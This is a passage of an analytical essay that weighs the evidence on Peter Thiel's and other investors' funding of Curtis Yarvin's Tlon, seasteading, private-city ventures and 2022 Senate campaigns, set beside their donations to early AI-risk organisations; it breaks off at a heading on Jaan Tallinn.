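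The investors could easily have found out about Yarvin's politics. In a 2010 post under the name Moldbug, he recommended a programming blog by his "good friend, C. Guy Yarvin", a joke that any careful reader would have understood. In 2013 the news site TechCrunch identified him as Moldbug and wrote about the links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley.

Balaji Srinivasan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, certainly knew about Yarvin's political following. The New York Times reported in 2021 that he had led the firm's investment in Tlon. The newspaper had also seen emails between him and Yarvin about the TechCrunch article, and Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) includes the passage describing them. Srinivasan suggested that it might be interesting to set the "Dark Enlightenment audience" on a single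 vulnerable reporter. Yarvin's readers would publish the reporter's private details and send hostile stories to advertisers and friends. Srinivasan evidently saw those readers as useful allies against the press. That goes beyond tolerating an odd founder, but it doesn't show that he shared Yarvin's support for monarchy. No similar messages have emerged from the Founders Fund partners who approved that firm's investment.

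Strange Loop, a programming conference, withdrew an invitation to Yarvin in 2015 because of his reputation. When another conference, LambdaConf, invited him the next year, five speakers and three sponsors pulled out. In *The Moldbug Variations*, an October 2017 article, Pein writes that Thiel "stood fast" through such troubles. But keeping the shares is weak evidence of loyalty, because an investor in a tiny private company can rarely sell them, and giving them away would have hurt only Founders Fund. A second investment after 2013 would have been much better evidence.

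Wolfe-Pauly also told The Verge that Thiel was not personally involved in Tlon. He had a motive to say this, because Thiel was then an adviser to President Trump and Tlon wanted ordinary customers. Still, the statement is plausible, since Founders Fund has several partners and a small early investment needs little of Thiel's attention. It could also be true in a narrow sense, if Thiel had recommended Yarvin to his partners and then played no part in running the company. The magazines The Point and Astra reported in 2022 that people at Urbit liked to talk up the connection with Thiel, and that he had backed some of its public events.

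Burnham's fellowship is weak evidence that the Thiel Foundation, which funded the Singularity Institute, also funded Yarvin's company, Tlon. Burnham won the fellowship as a teenager in 2011 with a plan to mine asteroids, before he met Yarvin and two years before Tlon existed. According to The Verge, he reportedly spent the money on projects unrelated to Tlon, and by 2017 he no longer worked with Yarvin.

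### Urbit after Yarvin's departure

Yarvin left Tlon in January 2019. According to Smith and Burrows, he kept some financial and intellectual involvement in Urbit. Urbit's first version for general users came out in April 2020, and The Point estimated in September 2022 that a few thousand people were active on it.

In the meantime, other people took over the project. Urbit's *People History* dates the Urbit Foundation to 2021, when it split off from Tlon. The foundation leads development of the core software, awards grants and organises events, while Tlon makes an app for communicating on the network. Josh Lehman, the foundation's executive director, denied that Urbit was digital feudalism and said that the hardest part of his earlier work at Tlon was distancing the project from Yarvin.

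That distance ended in April 2024, when the foundation's board fired Lehman and Yarvin came back as an informal "wartime C.E.O.". Several senior employees resigned in protest. In August 2024, CoinDesk found that people used Urbit mostly for private messages, group chats and developing Urbit itself. Tlon had begun offering free hosting, so users no longer had to run the software on their own machines.

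The following June, Compact published *The Rise and Fall of Urbit*, a title that fairly summarises the project's commercial prospects. Urbit's code is open source, so enthusiasts can continue to develop it without a company. Founders Fund, however, owns shares in Tlon, which would have to become a large and profitable business for the fund to make its money back many times over. Yarvin returned in 2024 to the foundation rather than to Tlon, and the foundation's board made the decision, so his return is not evidence of new support from Thiel.

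### What Thiel and Yarvin have said about each other

Thiel was first asked about the connection in 2014, after Pein wrote about it on the website of The Baffler, a left-wing magazine. A New York Times reporter asked for his reaction at a debate the magazine was hosting. Thiel called the article a "full-on conspiracy theory" and said he found it "vaguely flattering". He said nobody was sitting around plotting the future, though he sometimes thought it would be better if people were. Pein notes that Thiel didn't deny anything, but he didn't admit anything either, and a joke at a public event is poor evidence for or against the connection.

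After the debate, Yarvin emailed Pein to congratulate him on a book deal. Pein had not yet signed the contract and had mentioned the book only to people at The Baffler, one of whom had told Thiel that evening. Pein concluded that Thiel had passed on the news. Yarvin could have heard it another way, but Thiel would be the most direct route.

In a private message that same year, Thiel asked Yarvin how dangerous it was that people were linking them, according to Ava Kofman's profile of Yarvin in The New Yorker in June 2025. Thiel reassured himself that their critics would not believe in a conspiracy even if it hit them over the head. The message shows that the two friends discussed how to handle publicity and saw themselves as having the same opponents, but it doesn't show how much else they agreed on.

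In October 2017, BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Breitbart and Milo Smuggled White Nationalism* drew on a cache of emails in which Yarvin described his ties to Thiel. He was writing to Milo Yiannopoulos, then an editor at the right-wing news site Breitbart, who had consulted him in March 2016 for a guide to the alt-right. Shortly after the 2016 election, Yarvin told Yiannopoulos that he had been "coaching Thiel". When Yiannopoulos replied that Thiel certainly needed guidance on politics, Yarvin wrote, "Less than you might think!" He said that he had watched the election at Thiel's house, and that Thiel was "fully enlightened" but "just plays it very carefully". Thiel declined to comment.

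Yarvin had good reasons to exaggerate his friendship with Thiel to Yiannopoulos, who had a large following and was eager to be close to Thiel. Yiannopoulos had boasted to his boss, Steve Bannon, on the night Thiel gave him dinner in June 2016. But Yarvin did not expect the public to read his emails, so he was not using them to build a reputation.

Some of Yarvin's claims were also easier to check than others. The election-night visit is the most believable, because it is specific and Yiannopoulos knew Thiel well enough to ask him about it. "Coaching" could mean anything from regular lessons to a few conversations, and Yarvin partly withdrew the claim in his next message. Even Pein, who considers the two men ideological comrades, detects some boasting and doubts that Thiel relied on Yarvin for tactical advice.

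"Fully enlightened" is the hardest claim to assess. Pein takes it to mean that Thiel accepted the doctrines of the Dark Enlightenment, including its racism and its hatred of democracy. Two words in a jokey email are weak evidence for that. Yarvin also wrote that his hangover had lasted into Tuesday, although the election itself was on a Tuesday. He may have meant only that Thiel had lost his faith in democracy, as Thiel had said in print in 2009. And if Thiel "plays it very carefully", any moderate statement he makes could be explained as caution, so nothing he says in public could prove Yarvin wrong.

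The idea of hiding one's views came naturally to Yarvin. In November 2015, when Yiannopoulos was struggling with a crowd of neo-Nazi admirers, Yarvin advised him to treat them with patronising contempt. He explained that liberals shun communists because communists embarrass them in public, not out of hatred. Someone who thinks about politics this way will readily assume that a cautious friend secretly agrees with him.

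Thiel watched the election with Yarvin, but he also had reasons to back Trump that were unrelated to Yarvin. BuzzFeed News later reported that Thiel liked Trump's position as an outsider who might shake up a stale bureaucracy. One person close to Thiel at the time added a financial motive. A job in the new administration might have let him sell his shares in Facebook and Palantir without alarming other investors, and possibly without paying capital gains tax. The financial motive rests on this one anonymous source.

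In his biography of Thiel, *The Contrarian* (2021), Max Chafkin portrays Yarvin as the house political philosopher of Thiel's circle. Barton Gellman asked Thiel about Yarvin for a profile in The Atlantic in November 2023. Thiel praised Yarvin as an interesting and powerful historian but said his plan for a strongman would not work. He expected the result to look like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. He doubted that such a regime would even speed up science and technology, and thought it would be bad for individual rights.

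Thiel had an obvious interest in sounding moderate to a reporter from The Atlantic, but he didn't call Yarvin a crank or say that they hardly knew each other. He also gave detailed reasons, including a fear of slower technological progress, which is a real concern of his. The remarks fit his 2012 lectures at Stanford, where he compared founders to kings but denied that they were all-powerful. Thiel probably agrees with much of Yarvin's criticism of American government but rejects his solution.

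The journalist Max Read, in *Is Curtis Yarvin influential*, disagrees with the assumption in most articles that Yarvin supplied the ideas and Thiel the money. He suspects that Thiel already wanted power and found in Yarvin some intellectual justification for it. Kofman says something similar in The New Yorker's *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), a podcast about her profile. She rates Yarvin's influence on the right very highly, but adds that he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington.

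Thiel's stated influences support Read's view. According to Smith and Burrows, Thiel says the book that has influenced him most is *The Sovereign Individual* by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, published in 1997, ten years before Yarvin started his blog. It predicted that encrypted commerce would escape taxation, causing nation states to collapse. If Thiel already believed this in 1997, he did not need Yarvin to convince him in 2007 that democracy was finished.

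Yarvin has become more modest about his access to the powerful. In a New York Times interview quoted by The Bulwark, he said his ideas spread mostly through young staffers who spend too much time online. That account does not include the "coaching" of 2016. He may have been humble or discreet, or he may have found staffers more useful by then.

### The order of events

The table sets Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute beside his dealings with Yarvin.

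| Year | Singularity Institute | Yarvin and Tlon |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Thiel matches $100,000 of donations | – |
| 2007 | Thiel gives up to $200,000 towards a second match | Yarvin starts his blog |
| 2013 | Thiel offers a $250,000 match | Founders Fund invests in Tlon |
| 2014 | Thiel Foundation pays $250,000, and Thiel makes his last pledge | Thiel writes to Yarvin about the danger of being linked |
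| 2016 | – | Yarvin watches the election at Thiel's house, by his own account |

Thiel began his first donation match for the institute in December 2005, before neoreaction existed, so Yarvin's politics cannot have drawn him to Yudkowsky's work. Thiel might have come across Yarvin through the rationalists whose blogs they both read or paid for, but no source documents this.

In 2013 and 2014, Thiel's foundation was still supporting the institute while his venture firm was taking its stake in Tlon. The grants were larger, totalling $1,627,000 over a decade, which is more than Tlon raised from all its investors in 2013, even by Yarvin's figure. Judged by his spending, Thiel cared more about superintelligent AI than about Yarvin's plans for the internet, and far more about ageing than about either.

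The investment means that Thiel funded both Yarvin's company and early AI-risk organisations, but it is weak evidence that he agrees with Yarvin. The election-night visit, if Yarvin described it truthfully, is evidence that they were friends in 2016. The only direct evidence of whether Thiel agrees with him is Thiel's own words, which show that he shared Yarvin's enemies in 2014 but rejected Yarvin's idea of monarchy in 2023. The 2014 message came after the investment, so it can't show whether the friendship led to the investment or resulted from it.

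## Seasteads, private cities and political campaigns

Critics also count other Thiel ventures as support for neoreaction, but these are harder to classify than Yarvin's company, Tlon. Thiel paid for an institute that planned floating settlements, invested in a fund for private cities and backed the Senate campaigns of two men who had worked for him. The sums were much larger than anything his firm could have put into Tlon in 2013. Thiel was therefore a major patron of neoreaction if all of these recipients belong to it, but if none do, his known financial support for the movement comes to one small investment.

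### A test for the label

Classifying a project as neoreactionary because of who funded it would be circular, since the Singularity Institute would then count as neoreactionary. Including every project that helps people leave their governments would be too broad, because libertarians were trying to found new countries decades before Yarvin began blogging.

A project is neoreactionary if it plans a state under a single executive whom the residents cannot vote out, or if a leading neoreactionary writer runs it. If neither is true, but the project shares some of the movement's aims or its leaders recommend the movement's writers, it is reactionary-adjacent. Racism alone is not enough, since most racists do not want to run a country as a joint-stock company. A politician is neoreactionary if he wants to replace elections, and adjacent if he has only adopted some of Yarvin's other proposals.

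### The Seasteading Institute

Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute in April 2008 with another engineer, Wayne Gramlich. A seastead is a permanent home on a floating platform, ideally in international waters. The Seasteading Institute (2008) announced that it would set up autonomous ocean communities where people could try different social, political and legal systems. Friedman complained that government was the world's largest and least innovative industry, and he wanted many providers to compete for citizens.

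Thiel pledged $500,000 to start the Seasteading Institute. The institute's *PayPal Founder Peter Thiel Offers $100K in Matching Donations to TSI* (2010) announced a further grant of $250,000 and an offer to match up to $100,000 in other donations. According to The Outline's *Tech bros told they’re no longer allowed to colonize French Polynesia*, he had given $1.7 million by the time he resigned from the board in 2011. That is twice the announced amount, so about half the money must have been given with less publicity. Most of the $1.7 million probably came from his foundation, which gave over a million dollars according to Reason's *Is the Seasteading Dream Really Dead?*. The Thiel Foundation gave slightly less to the Singularity Institute, over about ten years rather than three.

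Two accounts of how Thiel heard about seasteading differ, though neither mentions Yarvin. According to The Seasteading Institute's *The History of TSI*, Jeff Lonsdale found Friedman and Gramlich's blog and told his brother Joe and their associate Ajay Royan, and the three approached Thiel. Baxter (2025), in *Seasteading is making a comeback*, writes that Friedman mentioned the project at a job interview and news of it spread.

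Gramlich did not share Friedman's libertarianism. He told Baxter that he had found *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel about heroic capitalists, boring and unrealistic. He was interested in how to keep a platform habitable in high winds and big waves. He kept telling Friedman that seasteaders could have any kind of government they wanted, but needed the technology first.

Building far out at sea was too expensive, so in 2016 the Seasteading Institute made an informal deal with French Polynesia to build close to its islands. Marc Collins Chen, who had brought the institute in while working for the islands' government, told Baxter that the engineering went well but the politics did not. The Americans wanted exemptions from tax and labour laws, and he came to think they were imagining a floating island for technology billionaires. Hundreds of people marched against the plan in Tahiti in 2017,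 and the government let the agreement lapse.

### Where the idea came from

In 1972, a Las Vegas millionaire piled sand on a South Pacific reef and proclaimed the Republic of Minerva, which was to have no taxes or welfare. Within a year, Tonga sent its army to clear the sand away, according to Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia*. In the 1990s, the Atlantis Project planned a libertarian island called Oceania. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Libertarianism and Extropia?*, recalled that he and the other organisers sold copies of a constitution for $30, bought a much larger model of the island than planned, and went into debt. Gramlich found the project on the web, decided it would cost far too much, and wrote the smaller proposal that attracted Friedman.

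Crocker was writing to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that *A Double Feature on the Extropians* describes as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky was a prominent Extropian, and Friedman later sat on the board of Humanity+, another transhumanist group, according to Cato Unbound's *Patri Friedman*. The Singularity Institute and the Seasteading Institute both have roots in a culture that existed ten years before Yarvin started his blog. An investor who liked that culture could have discovered both institutes without hearing of neoreaction.

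In 2012 Patri Friedman and Brad Taylor published a paper on competing governments at sea, which the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2012) described as the latest round of a family argument. Patri's grandfather, Milton Friedman, thought it was naive to hope for good government and that people had to constrain it. Patri's father, David, thought hoping for constrained government was just as naive and proposed replacing government with a market. Patri objected that no government would give up the territory. Seasteading avoids this problem by creating new places to live, so nobody has to persuade a government to reform itself.

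### Seasteads and Patchwork

Smith and Burrows name Friedman and Thiel beside Yarvin and Land as the four key figures of neoreaction, and treat seasteads as prototypes of the company-states it proposes. MacDougald, in *The Darkness Before the Right*, writes that if neoreactionaries have a political project, it is to break up the United States into "competing authoritarian seasteads on the model of Singapore".

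Seasteading resembles Patchwork, Yarvin's 2008 plan for a world of small corporate states. Friedman and Yarvin both want governments to compete for residents as companies compete for customers, and both expect governments to treat residents well for fear of losing them. Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* quotes Friedman calling free exit "the only Universal Human Right" and uses the remark to argue that leaving is better than voting. Friedman recommended Yarvin's blog in a 2009 essay and later wrote on Facebook that he was happy to see it inspire "an entire school of red pill political philosophy", according to The Daily Beast's *The New VC Idea That Surely Won’t Backfire*. Taking the "red pill", an image from the film *The Matrix*, means accepting an unwelcome truth.

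Friedman and Yarvin disagree about consent. Friedman called his scheme "dynamic geography". Lee (2010) explains in *The Problem with Seasteading* that platforms would band together to buy services such as policing, and any platform could detach itself if the service was poor. An unhappy resident would take his home with him, whereas in Patchwork he would have to leave it behind. Patchwork's companies would also govern "without regard to the residents' opinions", in Yarvin's words (quoted by Smith and Burrows), while Friedman's seasteaders could vote on everything if they liked. They would be unlikely to agree on a king, since the possible settlers listed by Prospect include economic migrants, a polygamous Mormon sect and gay people fleeing sharia law.

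Yarvin wanted something like a king. Xenogothic's *Centrism and the Business Ontology of Patchwork* (2018) quotes his description of the plan as "a modified version of monarchy", with a joint-stock company in place of the royal family. Friedman approved of the spread of democracy, which a committed neoreactionary would count as a disaster. In *Seasteading and Its Critics* (2009), he credited it and the fall of communism with doing far more for liberty than minor changes of policy.

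In practice the two schemes might be more alike. The political scientist Jason Sorens predicted in Cato Unbound's *Free Societies Are Neither Popular nor Disciplined* (2009) that organisers of seasteads would avoid internal democracy. He thought the first settlers would probably be very alienated from American society, and he did not expect them to support cautious leaders. A seastead run this way could be as undemocratic as one of Yarvin's realms, although residents could still detach their houses and leave.

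Yarvin doubted that seasteading would work because he thought American power covered the whole planet, and that a real escape would have to be into space. Friedman was more hopeful. He argued that the United States intervened abroad over only a few things, such as weapons research, terrorism, anonymous banking and drug exports, and that a seastead could ban those.

Seasteading therefore meets neither condition for being neoreactionary. The shared belief in exit and Friedman's praise for Yarvin make it reactionary-adjacent, but *Atlas Swam*, an academic article on the movement, better explains its origins, which it traces to techno-optimism, libertarian ideas of secession and anarcho-capitalism.

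### Thiel's essay of 2009

Thiel explained his interest in seasteading in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), published in Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online magazine. He was replying to an essay there by Friedman, who had argued that libertarians should put less effort into advocacy and more into demonstration projects. Thiel's reply is the best evidence of his politics in the years when he was funding both institutes, because it sets out his views at length and in his own words.

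He still called himself a libertarian but no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible, because he thought voters did not want free markets. He thought the 1920s were the last decade in which an American could be optimistic about politics. Since then, he wrote, the number of welfare beneficiaries had grown enormously and women had gained the vote. He considered both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians" and concluded that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction in terms.

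The remark about women caused an outcry. Thiel later wrote that it would be absurd to suggest taking away women's votes and that no class of people should be disenfranchised. He said he had only pointed out a well-known difference in how men and women vote, and that he had little hope that voting would make things better. He thought other rights were under siege in America, where he said the government was imprisoning people for using mild drugs, torturing people and forcing citizens to bail out reckless banks.

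Thiel proposed to escape politics through technology. The internet was already available, but an escape into a virtual world might be imaginary. Space was limitless, but rockets had improved little since the 1960s, and he expected no libertarian colonies there before 2050. He saw settling the oceans as less ready than the internet but more feasible than space, and called seasteading "a realistic risk".

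The essay is plainly hostile to democracy as it exists, and according to Smith and Burrows, both Yarvin and Land have pointed their readers to it. But Yarvin wanted to replace democratic government with a better-managed one, while Thiel wanted to get away from governments and proposed no ruler. Thiel wrote his line about freedom and democracy in 2009, but The Daily Beast misdates it to 2012, the year of Land's *The Dark Enlightenment*, an error that makes it easy to mistake Thiel for a follower of Land.

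The essay also helps to separate Thiel's motives for funding seasteading from his motives for funding the Singularity Institute. By April 2009 he had supported the institute for more than three years, but he did not mention AI among the technologies that might free people from politics. He was writing for libertarians and may have left it out because it would have needed a long explanation. Still, he explicitly tied seasteading to his politics, and in 2007 he had defended his gifts to the institute on quite different grounds.

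### Pronomos and the cities on land

Friedman left the institute in 2011 to build charter cities, new settlements where a host country allows special laws. His Honduran venture collapsed the next year, when the country's Supreme Court ruled the law it depended on unconstitutional, and he returned to his old job at Google. In 2019 he tried again with Pronomos Capital, a venture fund that invests in such cities.

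According to The Daily Beast, Pronomos raised $9 million that year from a group that included Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Balaji Srinivasan and Roger Ver, an early Bitcoin investor. By late 2023 it had raised at least $13.3 million in total. The amount each investor contributed is not public. Three of the four had ties to the firms that invested in Tlon: Thiel through Founders Fund, and Andreessen and Srinivasan through Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen co-founded. A small group of investors thus funded both Yarvin's company and Friedman's fund. The Daily Beast also writes that Thiel has "invested repeatedly in Yarvin's various startups", but the only such investment on record is Founders Fund's stake in Tlon.

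Friedman sounds most like Yarvin when he talks about Pronomos. In a 2020 podcast he said that his biggest challenge was persuading people to think of government as a product rather than in terms of morality, the popular will or national identity. Roger Burrows, one of the two scholars who studied Urbit, told The Daily Beast that applying corporate models to everyday life in this way is fascism. Friedman says he is trying to relieve poverty. He also denies favouring exit over voice, and says that the two complement each other and that exit is currently the weaker. In a 2013 speech, Srinivasan described his version of the idea as an "opt-in society" outside the United States, run by technology.

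Construction of Próspera, the most developed of the cities, began on the Honduran island of Roatán in 2020. Its taxes are in the low single digits, and a private arbitration centre replaces state courts. Companies can write their own regulations if a nine-member council approves them, and the founders choose four of its members. That is a lot of power for a developer, but much less than Yarvin would give a chief executive, and Próspera was never sovereign. In 2022 Honduras repealed the law that allowed the zone, and Próspera's developers responded by suing the country for $10.775 billion, nearly two-thirds of its annual budget.

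Sarah Moser, a geographer who studies new cities, calls these projects colonial. Her objection would hold even if nobody involved had read Yarvin, and some of the people involved show no interest in his politics. Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, the founding investor in Itana, a Pronomos project in Nigeria, said that free-market experiments with government belonged to "American cultural wars" that his country did not import. Pronomos is reactionary-adjacent for the same reasons as the Seasteading Institute, and the case is somewhat stronger because Friedman now describes government in nearly the same terms as Yarvin.

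### Praxis

Praxis is the strongest candidate for the label "neoreactionary". Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan started it in 2019 to build a city of 10,000 people on the Mediterranean. Pronomos invested in 2021. The other backers, according to The Daily Beast, were Srinivasan, the Winklevoss twins, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also gave money to AI-risk work. By late 2023 Praxis had raised nearly $20 million but had not announced a site.

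Most of the evidence about Brown's politics comes from The New York Times and Mother Jones, whose reporting The Daily Beast summarises. The Times obtained branding materials that praised "traditional, European/Western beauty standards". It reported that Brown told a speechwriter the idea for Praxis took shape when he saw looting in New York during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Former employees told Mother Jones that Brown thought monarchy was better than democracy and encouraged staff to read Julius Evola, a far-right Italian philosopher who sympathised with the Nazis.

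Brown denies all of this. He is right that the company was formed in 2019, before the protests, although the looting could have changed his idea of what the city was for. The former employees may hold grudges, but two of them separately mentioned Evola. Only one reported the remark about monarchy, which matters most because a city planned by a convinced monarchist would come close to passing the test.

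Praxis is poor evidence of what Thiel believes, whatever Brown's own views are. Thiel invested in the Pronomos fund two years before it invested in Praxis, and he has no other known connection with the project.

### The Senate campaigns of 2022

In 2009 Thiel advised libertarians to put their energy into something other than politics, but he stayed involved in politics himself. BuzzFeed News reported that he gave millions to long-shot presidential candidates such as Ron Paul and Carly Fiorina, $1.25 million in October 2016 towards Trump's election, and $850,000 in 2020 to a super PAC supporting Kris Kobach, an anti-immigration Senate candidate in Kansas.

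His donations for the 2022 elections were far larger. LittleSis, a database of the connections between powerful people, lists $13.5 million to Saving Arizona PAC, which supported Blake Masters, and $10 million to Protect Ohio Values PAC, which supported J.D. Vance. These sums are best read as minimums, since the list may have missed some gifts. It may also contain mistakes, as it includes $3 million each from Thiel to America Votes and the New Venture Fund, which support progressive causes. The Ohio figure is consistent with other accounts, which put his spending on Vance at more than $10 million. Masters lost, while Vance won his seat and became vice-president in 2025.

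Thiel knew both men well. Masters, the student who took notes at his 2012 lectures, became chief operating officer of Thiel Capital, which manages his personal investments. Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011 and later worked at Mithril Capital, a firm Thiel co-founded. Thiel might have supported them out of loyalty, or because he expected access to them in office, regardless of any interest in Yarvin's ideas.

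Vance has spoken warmly of Yarvin's ideas. HowTheLightGetsIn, a British philosophy festival, quotes him as saying "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin" before advising Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat in the federal government. Yarvin had long promoted a similar plan under the acronym RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". In ZNetwork's *The Dubious History of America’s Most Famous Monarchist*, the columnist Jamelle Bouie describes the two men as friends. The evidence that Masters admires Yarvin is weaker. The Daily Beast names him among the people who love Yarvin's writing but does not quote him on the subject.

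Yarvin proposes first dismissing civil servants and then replacing elected government with a chief executive. Vance has endorsed something like the first step, which makes him adjacent to neoreaction, but many American conservatives who accept elections also want to cut the bureaucracy.

In an interview that Politico published on January 30, 2025, Yarvin said he had met Vance at a party after the election and that Vance greeted him with "Yarvin, you reactionary fascist." The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* quotes the interview. Yarvin added that he did not think Vance meant it in a good or bad way. Yarvin is the only source for the exchange. If it happened as he described, it was probably a joke between acquaintances, and it could equally have reflected affection or a politician's wish to keep his distance.

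Gil Duran, who writes The Nerd Reich, calls Vance "largely the creation of Peter Thiel". Ian Ward, the reporter who interviewed Yarvin, disagreed with him in a 2024 radio discussion. Ward accepted that Vance owed Thiel a great deal politically but saw Thiel as one influence among several. He thought Vance mentioned thinkers like Yarvin partly to show that he belonged to the New Right, a loose group of Trump-era conservatives, and doubted that Vance took many concrete policies from those thinkers.

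Vance's record in the Senate supports Ward's view. Strange Matters' *Beyond Athens and Jerusalem* points out that Thiel has backed both Yarvin's circle and the national conservatives, who think free markets are destroying the family and want the state to repair the damage. In 2023 Vance, Thiel's candidate, endorsed a policy handbook that proposed paying families $250 to $350 a month for each child and letting unions bargain for whole industries. The payments would have created millions more welfare recipients, a group Thiel had complained in 2009 was bad for capitalism.

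Yarvin's views had also changed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* notes that he now praises democracy because it can install a strong leader, and expresses doubt that this position should still be called neoreaction. A donor who supported Yarvin's admirers in 2022 was therefore not necessarily supporting the corporate city-states he proposed in 2008.

### The dinner of July 2016

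Citing emails, BuzzFeed News reported in 2020 that Thiel had hosted a dinner on July 29, 2016 whose guests included Kevin DeAnna, a white nationalist. DeAnna had founded Youth for Western Civilization, a far-right student group, in 2006, and had described a state for white people as "the great dream of the White Republic". The morning after the dinner, an activist named Brendan Kissam emailed both men under the subject line "Right Wing Dinner Squad III", expecting them to have plenty of strategy to discuss. Thiel told DeAnna that he had "really enjoyed" meeting him and invited him to get in touch if he came to San Francisco.

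The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors hate groups, had been investigating the same emails. SPLC's *White Nationalist Who Met With Peter Thiel Admired Terroristic Literature* explains that DeAnna's former girlfriend Katie McHugh had photographed his unlocked computer in August 2016. At first she could supply only a 2018 screenshot that did not show when she had taken the picture. The SPLC later found the image in an archive of her phone backups, which dated it to between August 5 and September 15, 2016. It also verified a separate exchange in which DeAnna and his editors at VDARE, a white nationalist website, discussed the meeting.

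Nobody involved has publicly denied that the dinner happened. Thiel did not respond to BuzzFeed News and declined to comment to the SPLC. Peter Brimelow, the editor of VDARE, said he had no clear recollection of the events. The emails are therefore good evidence that Thiel met DeAnna and liked him. It is not known what they discussed or how much Thiel knew about his guest. DeAnna published most of his white nationalist writing under pseudonyms that the SPLC exposed only in 2020. However, his student group was publicly known, and Kissam knew about the pseudonyms.

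BuzzFeed News, citing two sources, also described a 2017 dinner in Washington at which Thiel met several people from the edges of the same movement. The dinners are evidence that Thiel was willing to associate with such people in 2016 and 2017, but neither report found that he gave any of them money. Greg Johnson, a white nationalist publisher who had never met Thiel, wrote in April 2020 that he no longer expected him to become "our George Soros", referring to the billionaire who funds liberal causes.

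### The disputed recipients compared

| Recipient | Payer | Sum | Kind of payment | Strength of the neoreactionary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasteading Institute | Thiel, probably mostly through his foundation | $1.7 million by 2011 | Grants | Weak: shares the idea of exit, but has libertarian roots and no plan for a monarch |
| Pronomos Capital | Thiel, Andreessen, Srinivasan, Ver and others | At least $13.3 million, including $9 million in 2019 | Venture investment | Weak to moderate: treats government as a product |
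| Praxis | Pronomos, Srinivasan, the Winklevoss twins, Bankman-Fried and others | Nearly $20 million by late 2023 | Venture investment | Moderate: depends on reports that Brown denies |
| Protect Ohio Values PAC, for Vance | Thiel | At least $10 million | Political donation | Weak to moderate: Vance cites Yarvin on the civil service |
| Saving Arizona PAC, for Masters | Thiel | At least $13.5 million | Political donation | Weak: Masters reportedly admires Yarvin |
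| DeAnna and other dinner guests | – | No known payment | – | Weak: DeAnna is a white nationalist, with no known plan for a corporate state |

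## Other investors who may have funded both sides

Thiel was one of thousands of donors to MIRI, and other investors joined him in Tlon, Pronomos and Praxis, but very few names appear on both sides. Six people besides Thiel are worth checking: Marc Andreessen, Sam Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Each has money, a connection with AI and some link, often a weak one, to neoreaction or the projects around it.

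Under a strict definition, an investor who funded both sides must have funded an AI-risk organisation and a project that is itself neoreactionary, such as Tlon. Under a looser definition, reactionary-adjacent projects such as Pronomos and Praxis also count. The looser definition is closer to the view of some critics, who treat private cities, campaigns for higher birth rates and Yarvin's monarchism as parts of one movement.

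### Marc Andreessen

After Thiel, Andreessen has the clearest record of funding Yarvin's side. The firm he co-founded, Andreessen Horowitz, bought shares in Tlon, and he invested in Pronomos. In The Information, Julia Black names him and Thiel among the billionaires influenced by Yarvin's thinking. He also wrote a blurb for *The Network State*, in which Balaji Srinivasan proposes that people who have given up on American society form communities around the world and join them into a single state. According to The Daily Beast, Andreessen called it Srinivasan's best idea to date.

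No gift from Andreessen to an AI-risk organisation has been found. He is not on MIRI's list of donors who gave $5,000 or more. (The Srinivasan listed as giving $58,310 is Guy, not Balaji.) Andreessen could have given anonymously, but his opinions make that very unlikely. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a machine is not alive and has no wants. That October, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. It argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and it named Nick Land, the philosopher of the Dark Enlightenment, as one of its "patron saints". In 2024 his firm opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm.

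Andreessen's essay does not directly address the Singularity Institute's warning, which was about an indifferent AI, not a malicious one. He invested in Yarvin's company but clearly wants AI developers left alone, so he fails the AI-risk part of the test under either reading.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and owned most of the trading firm Alameda Research. MIRI credits Alameda with giving $132,226. It lists the firm among its past contributors, meaning those who have given less than $500 in the last five years, so nearly all the money must have arrived before May 2021. That gift is enough to count Bankman-Fried as a funder of an early AI-risk organisation. He went on to give millions of dollars to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, and his charity, the FTX Future Fund, made grants for AI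 safety in 2022.

On the other side, Alameda took part in the $15 million round that Praxis announced in March 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Praxis Raises $15M in Series A Funding Round* (2022). The Block's *'Network State' project Praxis secures $525 million to build crypto-friendly city* also names Alameda as an earlier backer. Neither outlet gives the size of Alameda's stake. Alameda was one of several investors in the round, which brought Praxis's total funding to $19.2 million, including $4.2 million raised separately. The Daily Beast lists Bankman-Fried himself as a backer, but the investor was his trading firm, Alameda.

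Praxis said in 2022 that it was "designing economic and political systems" for its city, so an investor would have known that it planned some new kind of government, but not which kind. In a later announcement, quoted by The Block, the company promised a culture that would promote "the traditional values of Western Civilization". This is close to the branding that The New York Times reported and the founder, Dryden Brown, denied. However, many people who favour traditional values also support elections, and the announcement came after FTX had failed.

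Bankman-Fried counts as having funded both sides only on the loose reading. He was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party, which would be unusual for a reactionary. His trading firm bought stakes in many start-ups, several of them strange, and needed no political reason to invest in this one.

### Jaan Tallinn and the pronatalists

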